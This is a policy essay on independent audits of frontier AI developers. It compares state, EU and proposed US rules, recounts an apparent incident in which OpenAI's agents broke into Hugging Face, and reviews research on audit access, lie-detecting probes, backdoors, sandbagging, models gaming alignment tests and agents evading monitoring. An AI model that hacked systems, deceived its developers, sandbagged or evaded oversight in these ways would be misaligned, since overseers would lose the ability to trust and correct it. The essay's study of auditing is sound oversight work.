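Few people have the skills to audit AI developers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes developers turning to "a handful of small third-party groups", most of them nonprofits. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models. By contrast, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their work was fairly standard. If a fund needs someone to study deception in training runs, it may find only three candidates, two of whom recently worked for the developer.

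A short list of qualified auditors weakens the case for random assignment, but even a lottery among three keeps the developer from choosing the most lenient. A developer might have a fair reason to refuse an auditor, such as a rival's stake in it, so it could have one refusal per audit, with the reason published.

The shortage also results partly from how auditors are funded. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. People train for work that someone will pay for. The Fortune commentary supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, partly because it would create a market for outside verifiers. But a market takes years to produce experienced people, and developers are releasing new models every few months. For the next year or two, a rule barring auditors with any past tie to a developer would probably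 exclude too many of the people who can do the work.

The objection about access is right when it concerns auditors whom developers have not invited. METR lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 in partnership with developers, and the other three tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public. METR can therefore test a model without anyone's permission, but only after the model's public release. A safe harbour does not give auditors non-public information. Brundage and colleagues describe extensive use of such information as a standard feature of auditing in established industries, one that even the best AI assessments still lack.

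But a developer can agree in advance to admit any auditor assigned by a third body such as the fund. That auditor can then have the same desk space and access to records and models as one the developer chose. The developer gives up the choice of person but can still insist on confidentiality, security checks and rules about working for rivals.

The difficulty is getting the developer to agree, and to keep agreeing after a bad report. Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes, and no developer appointed them, so they already meet most of what critics of Accenture and METR ask for. But developers have made them no binding promise, and Anthropic bypassed the British one with Claude Mythos 5.1.

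## The case for setting access and independence by law

No law required Anthropic to send Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute. Supporters of legislation think any voluntary arrangement can fail in this way, because even a signed contract stops binding the developer when it ends.

Voluntary access is least reliable after an accident, when the public most needs outsiders to read the records but the company may face lawsuits and has more reason than usual to keep them out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, executives elsewhere in the industry could only ask for details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to publish its own review, conducted with "external advisors". OpenAI later let in three outside investigators, but the agreed scope left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.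 In a post on X, Michael Chen, who advises California's emergency services office on AI, called for a "third-party deep dive" into the findings on training. Developers must report serious incidents to that office, but California law gives it no power to send investigators.

The Institute for Law & AI adds that companies know far more than governments about AI and its risks, and may be reluctant to disclose serious incidents unless the law requires it. OpenAI disclosed this incident and let outsiders in without a legal order, so a law would matter more at a company that preferred to say nothing.

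### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains. New York's RAISE Act follows the same template and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that neither law has anything like the outside audit that Illinois will require.

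Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, so in December 2026 none of the three states yet requires an outside audit. The act will require annual outside audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

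The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may protect its secrets by making her read the materials on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. She then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Because the developer writes its own framework, it sets much of the standard it is audited against. If Larkspur's framework required a security team to approve every release, the auditor would have to report a significant pattern of skipped approvals. If the framework stated only that Larkspur "monitors its internal agents", she would struggle to fault monitoring that exists but works badly.

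Larkspur would have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It would have to describe and justify its redactions, as far as secrecy allows. But the law entitles state officials only to the redacted version, so they might learn no more than the public. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For any company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

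### Europe's power to demand access

The European Union can already compel access by law. Article 92 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, or to its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026.

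The Act sets no audit schedule for developers, so a model may go years without an official evaluation. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, adds a more regular duty. According to MINT Lab, AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, notes that signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The developer normally arranges evaluations under the Code, while the Commission decides who carries them out under Article 92.

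### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. It has not become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The act would explicitly give the auditor access to records, staff and systems. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

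The licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, including those for models it uses only internally. This is harder than checking whether the developer follows its own rules. Under the bill's loose standard, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use that standard to justify considerable catastrophic risk.

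At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would have to describe any important limit on the verifier's access. Officials could read the unredacted text, and if one of them complained that a redaction in the public version was excessive, an Under Secretary of Commerce would rule within 30 days. METR and Apollo have had to negotiate each of these terms or go without. Section 5, which sets the verifiers' duties, does not give them a right to publish anything themselves.

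Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Licensing may not keep those verifiers honest, since pollution auditors in Gujarat also needed certificates and made up readings anyway. But the bill has two safeguards against lenient verifiers. The department's rules would have to provide for revoking a verifier's licence if models it had passed proved inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The department could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as engineering colleges repeated the measurements in Gujarat. However, the bill shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

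The bill would replace some state law by barring states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called such an override a "non-starter" when an earlier draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Passing the bill could also leave a gap, because the requirement to hire a verifier would probably not bind anyone before 2028. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

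### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk from a short list, such as a biological weapon, would have to tell the department within 72 hours. To suspend the model, the department would then have to ask a federal judge. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a temporary order without going to court first.

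Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, incident reporting and third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The blogger Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of worrying more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, chiefly because the draft gives the government little power to write detailed rules and no emergency power to shut a model down. He thought the draft had better terms than the Act on auditors' access to information, and liked that auditors' work would be ongoing.

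Bullock also conceded that someone who distrusts the executive branch might want those powers cut back, since a president could abuse them against a disliked company. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That concern is a better reason to involve a judge before a shutdown than to drop licences for auditors, since registration alone would do little to keep a developer from hiring the most lenient registered evaluator.

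Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had advocated for months and that parts of it could be improved. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply, in which he promised to revise the wording on state law and make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. That would meet part of the objection, because a state could then require more of evaluators than registration.

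### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary terms. In a June 2026 executive order, it invited developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and specified that nothing in the programme was mandatory or part of a licensing regime, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The government kept the resulting framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

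On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary and notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". Each company promised four layers of control:

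- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the work and receive the reports

Under the Accord, the outside auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

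The Accord says almost nothing about access. It does not specify whether the auditor may read a model's chain of thought, inspect training data, interview staff or examine models the company uses only internally. It sets no minimum length for an audit and no test of independence. It also gives the public no right to read any of the results, since the auditor reports to the board committee.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The standards will cover the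 companies' controls, leaving each company and its auditor to agree on the terms of access. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, so they may have little left to do to meet the December deadline.

The Accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a signer that ignores a deadline risks only embarrassment and political displeasure.

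### Would any of them have opened OpenAI's doors?

The table compares the instruments. Its last column shows whether each one, had it been fully in force in July 2026, would have compelled OpenAI to accept an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A dash means the instrument, or the public account of it, does not settle the point.

| Instrument | Who must be audited | Who selects and pays | Access owed | What is published | If the developer refuses | Outside investigation of the break-in? |
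|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force); New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | – | – | Developers' own safety frameworks | – | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No, though a yearly audit might cover it later |
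| EU AI Act, Article 92 (enforceable since August 2026) | Any general-purpose model the Commission decides to evaluate | Commission selects | API, source code | – | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Possibly |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Signatories with the most advanced models | Developer | Adequate access, information and time | – | – | No |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Developer | Materials, records, staff, systems | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day | No |
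| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Developer, from a licensed list | Unredacted materials, records, staff, systems | Summary and redacted report; full report goes to the government | Up to $1 million a day | Yes, if the government ordered it |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Developers of advanced models | Developer may pay | – | Developers' reports on new models | – | – |
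| White House Accord (voluntary) | The six signers | Each company | Not defined | Nothing required | Nothing specified | No |

California's law failed at the first step. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The definitions explain why. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois closely tracks the California and New York definitions, and the Illinois text counts four things as critical safety incidents:

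- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

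The break-in injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. A prosecutor would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face, and that the deception revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI says it is far from clear whether any of the three state laws required a report. Even if Illinois's did, OpenAI would have had to give the state only the date, its reasons for reporting and a "short and plain statement" within 72 hours. The law does not provide for sending investigators afterwards.

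KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers, from California, New York and Illinois, responded to the hack in September by asking the companies for an industry-wide safety pact. All three states had already passed their safety laws.

Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control" of a model is enough to require a report, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would very likely have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could then have ordered an extra assessment, which the bill expressly allows after a critical safety incident. The verifier could have demanded training records and staff interviews to pursue the question outside the investigators' scope. A refusal could have cost OpenAI up to $1 million a day.

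But the department doesn't have to order such an assessment. The bill also leaves "loss of control" undefined, so OpenAI could argue that agents that overstepped during a test were never out of its control. And the bill doesn't require a different verifier for the new assessment, so it could go to the one OpenAI had already hired, which might then have to admit that it had missed something.

The European Commission could have sought access to a model involved in the attack on Hugging Face on the ground that the model posed a systemic risk. But that power is better suited to examining a model than to investigating an incident. One of the models was also unreleased, according to OpenAI's statement in KQED, so OpenAI could have argued that a law about models on the European market did not cover it. Signers of the Accord promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in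 unintended ways", but the Accord does not oblige anyone to investigate when a model does so.

### Rules that age, licences that exclude, and secrets that leak

SB 53 is good evidence for opponents who say that AI changes faster than legislation. Ten months after Newsom signed the law, its definition of an incident did not cover one of the best-known AI accidents so far. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants the law to set only the goal, leaving competing verifiers free to improve their methods. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons.

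This answers the objection for testing methods but not for the thresholds that determine which developers are covered. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law both set theirs at 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the federal bill, the department could raise that number by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law until Congress acts again. A simple fix would be to let the department lower the number too.

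Licensing can also protect established companies. This worry is fairly weak for developers, because the revenue and spending thresholds exempt small ones, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. It is more serious for auditors. An applicant for a federal licence would have to submit its methods, its procedures for correcting problems and its staff's qualifications. The first few organisations to get a licence could be hard to displace once they knew a developer's systems. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the barrier somewhat by letting licensed verifiers subcontract to specialists, and it would require yearly reports to Congress on how competitive the market is.

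A licence also gives the administration influence over who may audit, which it could use to favour friends or punish critics. Anthropic's draft avoids much of that danger. But giving up the licence would be a bad trade while developers choose and pay their own auditors, because it is then one of the few checks on lenient auditors. It would be safer to keep the licence, publish the reasons for each refusal and let courts review them.

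Compelled access creates security risks too. The Illinois and federal texts let developers keep documents on their own premises, so the auditor's visit may be less risky than the copies made afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could hold unredacted reports on the weaknesses of every leading developer. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive assessment reports, and their offices might be easier to break into than a developer like OpenAI.

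Technology can reduce this risk for some tests. According to MINT Lab, in the summer of 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The method still had gaps, since AVERI could not inspect all the code and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. It also suits tests with prepared questions better than investigations of accidents, which depend on reading logs and talking to engineers.

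An American law that forces developers to admit auditors would also have to survive a court challenge. Bullock thinks the access terms in Anthropic's draft have problems under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. A developer could use such a flaw to delay investigators for months after an accident, while memories faded and routine deletion removed logs. Congress could limit the damage by giving developers a quick hearing before a judge and requiring them to preserve every relevant record until the judge ruled.

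## How much access an audit needs

Illinois will let auditors see whatever is "reasonably necessary", and Europe's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access. Neither phrase makes clear whether an auditor may read a model's activations or search its training data. The access she needs depends on what she wants to find out. She can measure how often Larkspur's chatbot helps with fraud by sending it a few thousand requests and counting, but to learn why it sometimes helps, she has to look at how Larkspur trained it.

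### The black-box debate

Much of the early argument was about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. In 2024, Cen and Alur recommended it as the minimum, while *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argued that rigorous audits need more. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, summarise the objections to query-only audits in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so her results depend on her skill at prompting. Querying has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. If Larkspur's model turned malicious only when a prompt contained one particular nine-digit code, an auditor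 who sent a million prompts with random codes would have about one chance in a thousand of hitting it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not. This is good evidence that black-box auditors can miss something important that better-equipped ones find. It doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, which matters in a negotiation because a developer might agree to share only one.

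### Trading access for data or computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho asked what an auditor could use in place of access. They varied three resources together: how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts she had, and how much computing power she had.

For each task, the researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, in place of a human auditor. They trained the probe on examples with known answers, then scored it on examples it had not seen. They measured computing power by the probe's size, the number of values that training can adjust.

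They repeated this for every combination of the three resources, with 64 runs of each. The scores can then be plotted as contour lines, where every point on a line is an equally good audit. If a line runs from deep access with few queries to little access with many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

The probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes) and let the probe query each one 4 to 100 times. Deeper access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10.

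A fairness gap is a fact about a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it more precisely by collecting more outputs. If a hiring model accepts about half the applicants in each group, 100 queries split evenly between the groups give an estimate of the gap with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 queries, the margin falls to about 2 points. Someone investigating discrimination therefore benefits more from a high query limit than from access to the model's activations.

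In the swapped-answers task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a company whose hiring model rejected an applicant might report the model's answer for a similar applicant who was accepted. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers, and the probe had to tell swapped answers from honest ones. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

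The probe scored about 0.5 when it could see only the model's yes-or-no predictions, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe could also see the raw number behind each prediction. It rose by another 0.06 with access to the hidden layer nearest the output (hidden layers are the stages of calculation inside the model) and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The middle layer and queries beyond about 100 per model added almost nothing.

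The researchers made the cheating hard to spot by choosing substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real ones. When they dropped that requirement, an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw number alone. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how careful a dishonest developer is, which the auditor can't know beforehand.

**Lies by language models.** The last task used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama claimed that the city of Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts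 per model.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the text of the reply. Higher levels added a summary of the model's probabilities for its own words, and then up to six hidden layers, starting near the output. The first of these layers raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

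### A worked trade-off

Suppose an auditor of Gemma has 100 labelled transcripts and the word probabilities. With the largest probe in the study, she scores 0.788. If the developer also gives her access to one hidden layer, her score rises to 0.930. If the developer instead gives her another 2,900 labelled transcripts, it rises to 0.932. For this model and this kind of lie, access to one hidden layer improves the score about as much as having thirty times as many labelled transcripts.

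The same exchange has different results for the other models. The table gives average scores with the largest probe, and word probabilities were available in every case.

| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | 0.915 | 0.984 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | 0.883 | 0.961 |
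| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement calibrated on one model may be wrong for another. An auditor of Mistral should choose the transcripts, while an auditor of Qwen should insist on access to the hidden layer. Neither auditor could have known this from the results for Gemma.

The labels are also harder to get than the table suggests. The researchers knew which replies were lies because the dataset's creators had first checked what each model answered when nobody asked it to deceive. A real developer may have millions of transcripts and no reliable record of which contain lies. In that case, offering more transcripts instead of access would not help much.

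### What the probes cannot show

The lie-detection probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the hidden layers and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included models falsely denying that they knew the answer to a question, and choosing a wrong answer for a user who had said he wanted to cause harm. On those wrong choices, Llama's probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing. When the probes had access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts of the original kind slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lies. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie, which is of little use for detecting a model that lies for some other reason.

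This is a serious limit because auditors of advanced models worry most about deception that the model wasn't told to carry out and that they have no examples of. The near-perfect scores in the table don't justify confidence that auditors would catch it.

The two classifier tasks are even further from a real audit, because their models took five inputs, had three hidden layers and learned from artificial data. They help show why the value of access varies by task, but they are not a sound basis for deciding how many layers of a commercial model an auditor may see. The scores are a lower limit on what is possible, since a better method might get more out of the same resources. The study did not test access to weights, training data, company documents or staff, or the effect of a longer audit.

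The researchers also had to know the right answers in advance to score the probes. Their method can therefore estimate what access an auditor needs to answer a question someone has already posed, but not the value of access that lets an auditor discover a question nobody had thought of. The chance of such discoveries is the main argument for embedded evaluation.

Goyal, Cen and Ho conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. That would improve on rules that mention only access. The outside researcher whose account Larkspur closed after forty requests had the kind of access her question required, but not enough queries.

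### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to say what "appropriate" access could mean for tests of dangerous abilities. They proposed three levels of access, covering the model, information about it, and time, with each level including everything in the one before.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer tells her | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
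| 1 | Query it, along with versions from earlier in training and versions without safety training; read its chain of thought; switch off its safety filters | Risky topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, basic statements about internal tests, how its safeguards work | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Retrain it on her own data, change how it selects words, see word probabilities and the filters' responses | How its tools are configured, its settings in use, detailed methods behind internal tests | Large jumps in ability |
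| 3 | Read and change its activations, retrain it towards a goal she sets, inspect the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, safety datasets, rules on staff access | Even larger jumps, especially if release depends on the results |

Level 1 access can show what a model does when its safeguards are off, but it is a poor way to measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the word probabilities from level 2, she can calculate the chance of that exact answer. Retraining, which level 2 also allows, helps her find out whether a model that fails a dangerous task lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse.

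Level 3 is mainly for cases where the model's behaviour may be misleading. If a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test, its answers would look like those of a weaker model, but its activations might not. An auditor with the full internal test reports could also check whether the developer had seen better results than she had.

The first two levels give auditors at least 20 business days, more than METR had even with GPT-5, and the third gives them longer. Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is clearly within developers' reach today. They acknowledge one security problem with it, that an auditor may be able to work out details of a model's architecture from its word probabilities. Anthropic withholds the architecture even from METR's embedded team, so some developers may resist level 2 more than Charnock and colleagues expect.

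The levels come from published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has tested whether audits at level 3 catch more than audits at level 2. The study of probes gives some reason to doubt that more access always helps, but it covered only reading activations, not retraining a model or changing its activations, which may be the most valuable kinds of access on the list.

Charnock and colleagues also say that one kind of access does not appear to substitute for another, while the probe study found that more data could sometimes replace access to the model's internals. Both can be right, because extra transcripts made up for not seeing a hidden layer when the lies left traces in the text, but they would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

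According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026. That has begun to change with Goodfire's agreement, described by thezvi, to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. However, Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The names for levels of access also vary. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as part of black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues use "gray-box" more broadly, in a way that can include it. Goyal, Cen and Ho call word probabilities black-box in places, but Charnock and colleagues class them as gray-box. Two people could therefore sign a contract that promises "black-box access" and expect different things, so the contract should list what the auditor can do.

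### What an incident investigation needs

After an accident, an investigation has to explain why a model did something rather than what it can do. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a list of what outside investigators need. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

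The table pairs each kind of access on METR's list with a question that investigators would struggle to answer without it.

| Access | Question |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, in similar situations | Would the agents do it again, or do something worse in other circumstances? |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | What did the agents do, how did their reasoning develop, and did they deceive people or collude? |
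| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards did the company believe were active, and what did people do when they noticed a problem? |
| Searches of training data | How often did similar behaviour occur in training, and did the model earn rewards for it? |
| Retraining with some data removed | Which part of the training caused the behaviour? |

Investigators can start with transcripts, but these record only what happened. If an agent stopped after stealing one password, the transcript may not show whether it would have stolen ten if it had needed them. Investigators can find out by putting the same model in a similar situation many times and changing one detail at a time. They need the same model because a newer or safer version may behave differently.

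Searching the training data means using an AI model to read huge numbers of training episodes and flag those that resemble the incident. Suppose investigators at Larkspur find 3,000 episodes in which a model broke out of its test environment and earned a high score. These episodes would be a likely cause, but the model might have learned the habit elsewhere. To check, Larkspur could train another copy without them. If that copy still breaks out, the investigators have to look for another cause, and deleting the 3,000 episodes probably wouldn't fix the problem.

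Such an experiment could be very expensive with a large model. METR lists it as an aid to especially thorough investigations, so a developer that refused could still meet most of METR's requests. Investigators might learn something by using a smaller model or repeating only the last stage of training, although the result would be less certain.

The Hugging Face investigation lacked several of these items. The three investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the break-in, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho. The scope also excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned fixes, according to a METR summary reposted by beSpacific (2026). The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not test what else the main model would do or trace the behaviour to its origin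 in training.

Their six days were also too short to cover everything on the list. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts. This order is sensible as long as nobody treats the early inquiry as a substitute for the full one.

### What METR wants for regular assessments

In October 2026 METR proposed terms for assessing AI developers without waiting for an accident. According to CNA, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. METR organises the proposal around alignment, control and the speed of AI research.

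To assess alignment, METR wants to examine a developer's internal incidents and check whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems. Suppose a developer notices that its agents lie about failed tests, penalises the lies in training, and then sees them disappear from the records. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned which lies the developer can detect. A tester who receives only the finished model could see the same good behaviour in both cases.

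The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, similarly writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. To find out, an auditor needs to know what the developer penalised and when, and needs copies of the model from before and after the penalties. The auditor can then test whether the older copy told other lies that the newer one has learned to avoid.

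*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the developer's word is a poor substitute for outside review. A model might scheme against its training at some stage and show no sign of it at the end. Teams preparing a product for release have little commercial reason to look for this and, in the author's impression, very little time. Even if they looked and found nothing, the evidence would be too sensitive to publish. An outsider who has read the evidence can at least report whether it supports the developer's claim.

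To assess control, METR asks whether a developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught. The answer depends on the company's permissions, logs and alarms, so an auditor cannot find it by questioning a model through an API. The auditor needs to see how the monitoring works and try to evade it, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Tests of a model's skill are only indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, since a very capable model may make little difference if staff use it badly or computing power limits the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what deeper access can add. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but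 thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning, though METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also says that broad analysis and deep access allowed METR to put a limit on the risk in its Frontier Risk Report without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR is judging its own work, in a document for its supporters, and has an interest in getting more access. The claim is still plausible, because many of those earlier caveats concerned facts that only the developer knew.

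### Who decides what the question needs

Matching an auditor's access to the question being audited works reasonably well when the question is narrow and technical. An auditor measuring a fairness gap, for example, doesn't need the company's messages or its training code. But a developer that decides for itself what access the question requires, as OpenAI does, can use this principle to restrict access.

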